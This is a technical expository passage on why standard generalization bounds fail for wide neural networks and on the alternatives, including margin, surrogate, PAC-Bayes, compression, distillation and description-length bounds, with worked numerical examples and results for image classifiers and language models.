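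The usual proofs can't take advantage of the difference between the two directions, because symmetrization bounds the gap in each by the same quantity, twice the Rademacher complexity. In the linear example with $\delta=0.05$, for at least 95% of samples, some function in the class gets every example wrong. Twice the expected Rademacher complexity of the losses is therefore about 0.95 or more, which makes the standard bound useless. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which people usually state as one-sided, have the same problem.

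Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, also rule out one-sided bounds, under the additional assumption that a bound must work for a set of possible distributions. They assume this because whoever derives the bound won't know in advance which distribution produced the data.

In the linear example, suppose the class must also contain the usual results of training when the signal has the opposite sign, $x_1=-2yu$. Training on $S$ with the signal of every example reversed gives the same noise weights as before, but the signal weights become $-2nu$. On the original training set, this classifier has margins of about $-4+32=28$ and makes no mistakes. On new data from the original distribution, its margins are about $-4$, so it is wrong 99.996% of the time. Its true error exceeds its training error by almost 1, and a one-sided bound is supposed to prevent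 this large a gap.

### Functions that fit the data exactly

In the original linear example, the classifier that makes uniform convergence fail has an error of 1 on the sample in question, so training would never return it. Zhou and colleagues therefore restrict the class to functions that have zero training error on the actual sample and a small norm. This class depends on the data, but learning theory has long used this form of uniform convergence for problems where some function fits perfectly.

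"On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning" studies linear regression with a few useful features and an unlimited number of junk features, each with very small variance. The labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The smallest weights that fit the training data exactly use the junk features to absorb the label noise. These features have almost no effect on predictions for new inputs, so the squared error there approaches $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible value.

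Ordinary uniform convergence can't show this. The largest gap between true and sample error, over all weight vectors with norm no larger than the fitted one's, grows without limit as $n$ increases. Even for the smallest class that covers typical training runs, the two-sided bound is at least $3\sigma^2$. This is because flipping the sign of all junk features and refitting the weights gives a predictor that reproduces the original sample's noise with the wrong sign. Its residuals on that sample are twice the noise, so its squared error there is $4\sigma^2$, while its true error is $\sigma^2$.

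The result is exact when restricted to zero training error. Among all perfect fits whose norm is at most $\alpha$ times the smallest possible, the largest true error approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. A perfect fit with 10% more than the minimum norm therefore has an error of at most $1.21\sigma^2$ in the limit. This guarantee requires both a small norm and a perfect fit. The constants also matter, since an earlier general theorem of this type had a factor of $200{,}000(\ln n)^3$.

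Glasgow and colleagues report that Koehler and others extended this approach in 2021, but that Yang and others found such bounds were still loose for the smallest-norm solution. The approach also isn't enough for the linear classifier, because reversing the good classifier's signal weights produces one that has the same norm and fits the training set perfectly but is wrong almost everywhere.

The size of the margin distinguishes the two classifiers. It is 36 for the good one and 28 for the reversed one. A bound proportional to $1/\gamma$ has to be about 1 at a margin of 28, so it is still about 0.78 at 36. Even a classifier with no signal weights, which has a true error of one half, has margins of about 34 when rescaled to the same length.

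Glasgow and colleagues prove a different kind of margin bound that handles such cases. In a similar linear problem, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the largest possible has almost no test error once the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, but a classifier with half the largest margin can fail completely. The bound works over a range of signal strengths where one-sided uniform convergence and ordinary margin bounds fail. They prove a similar result for a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, trained on data that no linear classifier can separate. Both results require the input dimension to be at least a constant times $n$. When $n$ is much larger than the dimension, uniform convergence should work.

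### Bounding a simpler function

Another reply keeps uniform convergence but applies it to a different function. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained function $f$ with a simpler surrogate $q$:

$$E(f)-\hat E(f)=\big[E(f)-E(q)\big]+\big[E(q)-\hat E(q)\big]+\big[\hat E(q)-\hat E(f)\big].$$

Only the middle term needs uniform convergence, and only over the class of surrogates. The other two terms need separate arguments. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a surrogate $q$ whose true error and training error are both zero, so the remaining difference is the 0.00004 calculated above. Nagarajan and Kolter mention this classifier, but object that a bound for it doesn't fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. Much of the explanation is in the first term, which here comes from a direct calculation.

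Negrea and colleagues give an example in which a small change is enough. The inputs are strings of, say, 100 random bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. The trained function is wrong only on the strings made by flipping every bit of a training input. With 1,000 examples, its true error is at most $1{,}000/2^{100}$, yet two-sided uniform convergence fails almost completely, because the flipped strings form an equally likely sample on which the function is always wrong.

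The surrogate replaces the first 20 bits of each training input with new random bits for every prediction. This doesn't change the average true error, but the surrogate's probability of error on any given input, including the opposites of the training inputs, is at most about 0.001. The resulting bound on the original function's gap is 0.014, and replacing 30 bits lowers it to about 0.00001. For regression with noisy labels, a suitable surrogate is the smallest-norm fit to the same inputs with the label noise removed.

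Both examples use knowledge of the problem to choose the surrogate. For a deep network trained on images, one would have to find a simpler function and show that its true error is similar to the network's.

### Bounds that depend only on the trained model

Bartlett and Long also prove a negative result of their own for one-sided bounds, however they are derived. It concerns linear regression with noisy labels, where training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. The bound must hold for a broad set of distributions, and it may be any function of the trained weights, $n$ and the failure probability that doesn't get worse too quickly with more data. For some quite ordinary distributions, the excess error (the true error minus the lowest possible) is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half of the time.

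The proof compares two situations that produce the same trained weights.

1. In the first, the inputs come from a finite list of about $n$ points, so the same inputs come up again in testing. If there are exactly $n$ points and $n$ draws, about 37% of the points appear exactly once in the sample. The fitted function reproduces the noisy label at each of these points, and this adds the variance of the noise to the squared error there. The excess error is therefore at least 0.37 times that variance, however large $n$ is.
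2. In the second, the inputs come from a continuous distribution with many directions of small variance. A test input never repeats a training input, so the fitted noise does almost no harm.
3. The smallest-norm fit depends only on the distinct inputs and the average label at each. One can choose the label noise and sample size in the second situation so that these have the same distribution in both. The trained weights then look the same too.
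4. A valid bound has to be large in the first situation. It can't tell the two apart, so it is also large in the second.

A better bound needs information that the weights don't contain, for instance about the distribution of inputs. Nagarajan later suggested getting this information from unlabelled data. The theorem doesn't rule out bounds for training methods that avoid fitting the noise.

### Training with explicit regularization

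The third requirement excludes explicit penalties on the weights, which one NeurIPS reviewer of *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) objected to. The reviewer called the construction "a bit of a 'straw man'" because it uses no regularization, which is meant to keep the norms small. After the authors replied that people often train networks successfully without regularization, the reviewer raised the score to 8 but still asked for more discussion. Another reviewer didn't think the claim in the title was correct. In the paper, Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularization such as weight decay, but that the regularized case isn't the main puzzle.

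The later results weaken the objection but don't remove it. Minimizing the logistic loss with a very small penalty on squared weights leads to the classifier with the largest margin. Glasgow and colleagues show that uniform convergence can fail for such classifiers, and that regularization can't prevent the overfitting in the problems they study. But those problems are still specially designed, and they have at least as many dimensions as training examples, up to a constant factor.

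Regularized training can also come with strong guarantees. In *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions whose labels are a polynomial function of a few hidden directions. In general, no method can learn such functions from fewer than on the order of $d$ examples. They prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn them from a number of examples equal to $d$ raised to a power that approaches 1 as $d$ grows. This power falls slowly. If the strongest hidden direction has twice the signal of the weakest, the power is about 1.63 at $d=1{,}000$ and 1.45 at $d=1{,}000{,}000$.

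The proof gets this sample size without uniform convergence over all networks. It directly follows the first stage of training, which changes only the hidden weights and takes about four steps at $d=1{,}000$. Each step roughly multiplies a unit's weights by a matrix computed from the data, which strengthens the hidden directions relative to the noise. Too few steps leave too much noise, and too many make the weaker directions disappear. Training then fixes the hidden weights and fits the output weights to new data with weight decay. The proof outline handles this stage with "a standard kernel method argument". The ordinary Rademacher bound for linear predictors can be used here, since only the output weights change and weight decay limits their norm.

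For suitable activations, the final bound on the test loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt h+1/\sqrt n$, so it falls as the network gets wider. But with the same signal ratio, $d=1{,}000$ and a polynomial of degree 2, this sum is multiplied by about a billion, even using the smaller of the two factors the paper gives and not counting unspecified constants.

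## Bounds from compression and short descriptions

The bounds so far depend on the size of a class of networks, and the last section showed that even the smallest useful class can be too large. Another approach is to count the bits needed to describe the single function that training returned. Width does not appear in the formula for this bound, so its usefulness for wide networks depends on whether they have short descriptions after training.

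### A union bound with unequal shares

The finite-class bound divides the failure probability $\delta$ equally among the functions, but the shares can differ as long as they add up to at most $\delta$.

A code chosen before seeing the data assigns each function $f$ a binary codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another. The length of $f$'s codeword in bits is $K(f)$.

1. Flip a fair coin again and again. The flips begin with $f$'s codeword with probability $2^{-K(f)}$. They can begin with only one codeword, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.
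2. Give $f$ the failure probability $\delta\,2^{-K(f)}$. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality says that $E(f)-\hat E(f)$ reaches $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Set the two equal and solve for $\varepsilon$.
3. By the union bound, all functions satisfy their limits together with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$E(f)-\hat E(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{K(f)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

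If all codewords have the same length, this bound reduces to the one-sided finite-class bound. It is also close to a PAC-Bayes bound, because $K(f)\ln 2$ is the divergence between a distribution that assigns $f$ probability 1 and a prior that assigns it probability $2^{-K(f)}$.

With $n=60{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if the description is no longer than about 1,727 bits, whatever the width. That is enough for about 54 32-bit numbers, while a single hidden unit on MNIST has 784 input weights. The bound becomes vacuous at about 173,000 bits, or 2.9 bits per training example. Listing the weights for 1,000 hidden units at 32 bits each takes about 25 million bits.

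The bound also differs between true and random labels, as a useful bound must. At most $2^K$ functions have codewords of $K$ bits or fewer, so the chance that one of them matches $n$ uniformly random binary labels is at most $2^{K-n}$. A function that fits 60,000 such labels therefore almost certainly needs a codeword of 59,990 bits or more, which makes its bound at least 0.59, compared with a real gap of about 0.5.

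A description can leave out whatever was fixed before training. A random number generator and its seed reproduce the initial weights at any width, so an untrained network has a very short description, consistent with its negligible generalization gap. Suppose training then changed only a few of the 786,001 parameters of a network with 1,000 hidden units. Each change takes 28 bits to describe, 20 to name the parameter and 8 to give its new value, so 1,727 bits cover about 60 changes. The number of bits needed to name a parameter grows only logarithmically with width, reaching 30 at a million hidden units, where the same budget still allows 45 changes.

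However, ordinary training changes nearly all the weights, so getting a short description requires replacing the trained network with a simpler one that makes almost the same predictions.

### Descriptions with noise

One way to save bits is to leave the weights imprecise. Dziugaite and Roy did this for networks trained to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the trained weights, they fitted a Gaussian distribution $Q$ with a separate variance $s$ for every weight. Their prior $P$ was a Gaussian centred on the initial weights $w^0$, with one variance $\lambda$ for all of them. Each weight then adds

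$$\frac12\Big(\frac s\lambda-1-\ln\frac s\lambda+\frac{(w-w^0)^2}{\lambda}\Big)$$

to the divergence. Fixing a weight to within a tenth of the prior's standard deviation costs about 2.6 bits, plus the cost of moving it. A weight that stays at its initial value with variance $\lambda$ costs nothing, so in principle a wide network's unneeded weights are free. The 2017 PAC-Bayes formula used the same noise everywhere and so contained a factor of $h$.

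They minimized the noisy network's training loss plus a complexity term by gradient descent, over 200,000 steps. For the final values they used a sharper form of the PAC-Bayes theorem,

$$\hat E_Q\ln\frac{\hat E_Q}{E_Q}+(1-\hat E_Q)\ln\frac{1-\hat E_Q}{1-E_Q}\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1},$$

where $\hat E_Q$ and $E_Q$ are the average training and true errors of the noisy network. This form helps when the training error is small. For 600 hidden units, a training error of 2.8% and a divergence of 5,144 give a bound of 16.1%, while the usual square-root form would give about 24%. The table converts the divergences to bits.

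| Hidden layers | Parameters | Divergence in bits | Bound on the error | Test error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 7,400 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 8,600 | 17.9% | 3.5% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 8,400 | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| 600, 600 | 832,000 | 9,400 | 18.6% | 3.3% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 12,300 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 11,300 | 20.1% | 3.2% |
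| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 290,000 | vacuous | 50.3% |

These bounds on the error rate are useful even though they come from 55,000 images and the networks have up to 43 times as many parameters as images. A network trained on random labels needs 39 times as many bits as the same network trained on true labels. But the bound rises with width while the test error stays flat. In these few runs, the number of bits grows roughly as the fourth root of the width.

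Part of that growth may come from how the bound is calculated. Swapping two hidden units doesn't change the function, so a network can compute the same function with many settings of its weights, and wider networks have more of these settings. The formula compares distributions over weights without accounting for this duplication. Dziugaite and Roy think the true PAC-Bayes bounds might be substantially smaller.

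### Compressing the layers

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, replace the trained network $f$ with a network $g$ that has $q$ adjustable numbers, each with $r$ possible values. That is a description of $q\log_2r$ bits. If the scores of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\gamma$ on every training example, then with high probability

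$$E(g)\le\hat E_\gamma(f)+O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{q\ln r}{n}}\Big).$$

A linear classifier shows why a margin makes compression possible. Suppose the weight vector $w$ and all inputs have length 1, and every training margin is at least $\gamma$. Each coordinate $w_i$ is independently replaced with $\gamma^2/(8w_i)$ with probability $8w_i^2/\gamma^2$, and otherwise set to zero. If that probability would exceed 1, $w_i$ is left unchanged. Each coordinate keeps its expected value, and the expected number of nonzero coordinates is at most $8/\gamma^2$, or 32 for $\gamma=0.5$, regardless of the dimension. On any given input, the score changes by $\gamma$ or more with probability at most 1/8. A random rotation of the inputs, chosen in advance, makes larger errors even less likely.

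The simplest way to compress a deep network is to drop the small singular values of each weight matrix. This gives a short new proof of the 2017 spectral bound. The proof also gives the bound's factor of $h$, because an $h\times h$ matrix of rank $r$ takes $2hr$ numbers to write down.

Arora and colleagues then compress more strongly with random projections. They draw $k$ matrices $M_1,\dots,M_k$ of random signs before seeing the data. To store a weight matrix $W$, they multiply it entry by entry with each $M_i$, add up the products, and keep only the $k$ sums. Multiplying each $M_i$ by its sum and averaging gives an approximation of $W$. The $k$ needed for a given error relative to $\|W\|_F$ hardly depends on the dimensions of $W$.

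How large an error the network tolerates depends on the data. The layer cushion $\mu$ is the largest number for which $\|Wx\|\ge\mu\|W\|_F\|x\|$ for every training example, where $x$ is the input to that layer. Random noise in $h$ dimensions is typically stretched by only about $\|W\|_F/\sqrt h$. A cushion well above $1/\sqrt h$ therefore means that the layer passes on real signals much better than noise, so errors from compression fade in later layers. A second cushion measures the same effect across several layers. Apart from constants, depth and logarithms, a layer then needs about

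$$\frac{1}{\mu^2\,\mu_{\to}^2}$$

numbers, where $\mu_\to$ is the smallest of the cushions across layers.

The bound still depends on width because $\mu_\to$ is by definition at most $1/\sqrt h$, so each layer needs at least $h/\mu^2$ numbers. With random weights, $\mu$ is about $1/\sqrt h$ and the count is about $h^2$, which is no compression. If training raises $\mu$ to $\tfrac14$ in a layer with 1,024 units, the count can fall from about a million to 16,384, but for fixed $\mu$ it still grows in proportion to $h$.

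In a VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 to 92.45% validation accuracy, the later layers compressed well and some early ones not at all:

| Layer | Actual parameters | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

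The effective parameters of these seven layers alone add up to about 4.2 million. With 50,000 training images, the square root of the ratio of parameters to images is about 9, so the bound is vacuous even without its constants. For fully connected networks, the proof multiplies the parameter count by at least 72 times the square of the depth, which is about 26,000 for 19 layers. The norm-based bounds computed in the paper for the same network were far larger, and the smallest was about $10^{15}$. An AlexNet trained on true labels had larger cushions than one trained on random labels. The experiments didn't vary the width.

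*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) combined a PAC-Bayes bound with existing software for compressing networks to fit on phones. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for modern convolutional networks, though again only for the compressed versions.

### From the compressed network back to the original

Most of these bounds do not apply directly to the network that training produced. Dziugaite and Roy bound the average error of networks with noisy weights, and Arora and colleagues bound the error of $g$. The original $f$ agrees with $g$ on the training examples but could differ from it elsewhere.

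For some networks, every code has this problem. In the linear example with a million noise dimensions, any two-sided bound for the trained classifier must be close to 1. The description-length bound has a two-sided version, so with 1,000 examples the classifier must need about 2,880 bits or more under every code chosen in advance. Only a simplified classifier, such as the one without noise weights, can have a short description.

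Bounding the error of $f$ itself requires showing that $f$ and $g$ also agree on new inputs. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) provides a framework that extends the bounds of Arora and colleagues to the original network. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (Hsu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that checking agreement doesn't require labels.

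Distillation means training a network $g$ to reproduce the outputs of another network $f$. Write $\phi(f(x))$ for the class probabilities that $f$ assigns to $x$. If $f$ chooses a wrong class, it gives the correct class $y$ a probability of at most one half. It follows that

$$E(f)\le2\,\mathbb E\,\|\phi(f(x))-\phi(g(x))\|_1+2\,\mathbb E\big[1-\phi(g(x))_y\big],$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over the classes. The second term involves only the simple network $g$, so an ordinary uniform convergence bound can handle it. The first term needs inputs but no labels, and Hsu and colleagues estimate it on $m$ generated inputs. The complexity of $f$ then shrinks as $m$ grows, and $m$ can be as large as the computing budget allows. (A fresh batch of inputs, generated after both networks are finished, would make even this term unnecessary, because Hoeffding's inequality covers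 a single fixed pair.)

The generated inputs have to cover the real distribution, which is the weak point. Half are uniformly random points and half are training inputs with Gaussian noise. If the data density is smooth enough, it exceeds the density of the generated inputs by a factor of at most 4 plus a correction, and this factor multiplies the measured disagreement. For inputs with 784 pixels, the correction shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/786}$ (apart from a logarithm), so in practice it doesn't shrink.

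For an eight-layer ResNet, a standard bound on the generalization gap was about $10^{15}$, while the measured gap was about 0.1. Distillation lowered the bound by a factor of roughly $10^{10}$ with hardly any change in the network's outputs, but the resulting bound of about $10^5$ is still vacuous.

The comparison across widths is more encouraging. Hsu and colleagues trained fully connected six-layer networks with widths of 64, 256 and 1,024 on MNIST until the training error was zero. They divided each network's margins by its complexity bound and plotted the distributions. Before distillation, the three distributions differed and all lay close to zero. After distillation, they were nearly identical and far from zero. The distilled networks had as many units as the originals, so the change came from smaller weights, not narrower layers. Randomizing a quarter of the labels clearly shrank the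 normalized margins, so the distilled bound was also sensitive to label noise.

They also tried compressing the network within the proof. The proof of their other theorem replaces each wide layer with a narrower one by randomly sampling its units, and the resulting bound applies directly to $f$ without generated inputs. The bound depends on each layer's ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm, and it falls only like $n^{-1/4}$. After the margins were divided by this bound, the results for different widths were still visibly separated. Distilling the network afterwards also lowered the bound a lot, so the compression in the proof had left out much of the possible simplification.

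### Language models

For language models, a non-vacuous bound requires a description far shorter than the list of weights. A hypothetical model with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits of weights. If it is trained on 10 million documents and each document counts as one example, a bound on its error rate is vacuous when the description is longer than 29 million bits, so the description has to be about 550 times shorter than the list.

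Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, computed the first non-vacuous bounds for such models with a method called SubLoRA. It writes the weights as

$$\theta=\theta_0+\mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting point, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. A rank-4 change to a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix takes 8,192 numbers instead of about a million. SubLoRA then generates all these numbers by multiplying a much shorter vector $w$ by a fixed matrix $P$. Only $w$ needs describing, and its length can be chosen independently of the model's width. A longer $w$ lowers the training loss but adds bits, so some intermediate length gives the best bound.

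SubLoRA gave non-vacuous bounds on both the bits needed to encode each token (a word or piece of a word) and the top-1 error, which is how often the model's most likely next token is wrong. LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds for top-1 error. As with images, the bound applies to a model trained in this restricted form.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with an upper limit, and the encoding loss has none. Mixing a little uniform guessing into the predictions gives it one. With 50,000 possible tokens and 10% guessing, the loss on any token is at most 19 bits. The square root in the bound is then multiplied by about 19, so these bounds are looser than those for error rates.

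*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points. If the documents in the example have 1,000 tokens each, the limit rises from 29 million to 29 billion bits, so even the uncompressed model fits. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, but some versions of Hoeffding's inequality allow each item in a sequence to depend on the earlier ones. The resulting bound applies to the expected loss on the next token given the contexts that occurred in training, which is weaker than a bound for new documents.

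According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), the guarantee can improve as models grow. Compute-optimal training divides a computing budget between model size and data to minimize loss, and a common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. With 4 bits per parameter, the number of bits per token is then 0.2 at every size, and the square root in the bound stays at 0.26. The square root falls if larger models tolerate coarser rounding, for example to 0.23 at 3 bits. Here the data grow along with the model, whereas the data set stays fixed when only the network's width is increased.

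### Few distinct units in a wide layer

A wide network would also have a short description if many of its units were copies of one another. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, prove that training can produce such copies. Their network averages over one hidden layer of ReLU units and is trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise. When the number of units goes to infinity and the added noise then goes to zero, the units' input weights and biases line up along finitely many directions. ReLUs with the same direction act as one, so the network is equivalent to a finite one.

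The number of directions is at most $2P-1$, where $P$ is the number of ways a hyperplane can split the training inputs into two groups (one group may be empty). This is because, among units that are active on the same training inputs, the loss depends on the input weights in a simple way, and only a few directions can be best. Each remaining direction has its own pattern of active, inactive and borderline training inputs. In an example with two inputs and 1,000 units, the trained units lined up along a small number of directions.

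The theorem holds for any positive weight decay, with only mild assumptions on the data and the initial weights. But it also requires the distribution of the units to converge as the noise vanishes, which Liang and colleagues haven't proved in general. The collapse is exact only in that limit, since any remaining noise spreads the units out.

Limiting the number of directions isn't enough for a useful generalization bound, because the limit grows with the training set. It is 91 for 10 points in general position in the plane and more than $10^{1800}$ for 60,000 points in 784 dimensions. Even functions with a limited number of linear pieces form a large class. At 8 bits per number, a single unit with 784 input weights, a bias and an output weight takes 6,288 bits, more than three times the number allowed for a generalization gap of 0.1.

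Counting pieces can work in special cases. Liang and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Safran and others for classification with one-dimensional inputs and labels generated by a network with $r$ units. In this setting, the number of pieces in the trained function depends on $r$ and not on the number of examples, and the error rate depends only on where the output changes sign.

For their own setting, Liang and colleagues point to a limit on the steepness of the learned function that involves neither the width nor the number of directions. This limit leads to a generalization bound. However, when the input dimension $d$ is high, the complexity of all functions with limited steepness falls only like $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ training examples, so for images the bound would hardly improve with more data.

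### Describing the training set instead

There is also a way to avoid describing the network altogether. Suppose the training method involves no randomness and ignores the order of the examples. The learned function then depends only on how often each possible example occurs in the training set. With $N$ possible examples, there are at most $(n+1)^N$ lists of counts and so at most that many learned functions, however wide the network is. The finite-class argument gives

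$$E(f)-\hat E(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{N\ln(n+1)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 possible examples and $n=10{,}000$, this is 0.21.

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, extend this idea to uneven distributions and to infinitely many possible examples. They replace $\ln N$ with the Rényi entropy of the data,

$$H_\alpha=\frac1{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_zQ(z)^\alpha,\qquad 0\le\alpha<1,$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability of example $z$. If $N$ examples are equally likely, $H_\alpha=\ln N$, so $e^{H_\alpha}$ works as an effective number of different examples. The gap is small once $n$ is sufficiently large compared with this number.

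The bound holds for any model, but it is informative only when examples repeat. With 60,000 draws from equally likely examples and $\delta=0.05$ split evenly over the theorem's three conditions, the bound is below 1 only if there are fewer than about 2,700 possible examples, so that each occurs at least about 22 times on average. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so the bound is vacuous for ordinary image data.

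Suzuki and Wang use the bound to explain why random labels increase the gap. Replacing fixed labels with uniformly random ones from ten classes adds $\ln10$ to the entropy, so the theorem requires ten times as much data. On image data, however, the bounds for fixed and random labels are both vacuous. They also prove that a number of examples of order $e^{H_\alpha}$ is necessary if the true function could be anything, so no bound that covers every model and every true function can require much less data. The theorem's only assumption about training is that the method is deterministic and ignores the order of the examples. This excludes stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the most common training methods, because both involve randomness.

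### The choice of code

Description length depends on the code, and the bound fails if the code depends on the training data. Someone who picks the code after training could give the trained network the one-bit codeword "0". The formula would then limit the gap to 0.006 at $n=60{,}000$, even for a network that had memorized random labels. Trying several compression methods is allowed if the description includes an index for the method used, which adds 10 bits when choosing the best of 1,000 methods.

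Even an honest code can be a bad choice, because every code favours some functions, and any function is short in some code. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what could justify choosing one code over another, other than past success. They propose measuring a description's length relative to all the information already available. For example, *Hamlet* takes many bits to write out, but a short command can fetch it from the internet. A program may likewise refer to any existing language, library or data set, so the choice of programming language matters less.

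Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next bit of a sequence by averaging over all programs. A program of $K$ bits has weight of about $2^{-K}$, as in the union bound above. The average gives the sequence at least this weight times the probability that the program gives it, so its total log loss exceeds the program's by at most $K$ bits, apart from a constant. The theorem tightens this bound by counting only the bits of the program that carry information about the data beyond what was already available.

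Width doesn't appear in the theorem because a network of any size is one more program. But the theorem compares the total losses of two predictors and doesn't limit the gap between training and test error. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, so the theorem is a standard for judging learning methods and doesn't give a numerical bound for a trained network.

A 2024 result by Buzaglo and others, which Ebtekar and colleagues discuss, is more relevant to width. In a wide network, functions that much narrower networks can also compute take up a disproportionately large part of the weight space. If random weights compute a function with probability $2^{-K}$, a code based on those probabilities describes the function in about $K$ bits. So a wide network can have a short description even though its list of weights is long. The result concerns networks found by drawing random weights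 until the network fits the data, and it is still unclear how far it carries over to gradient descent.
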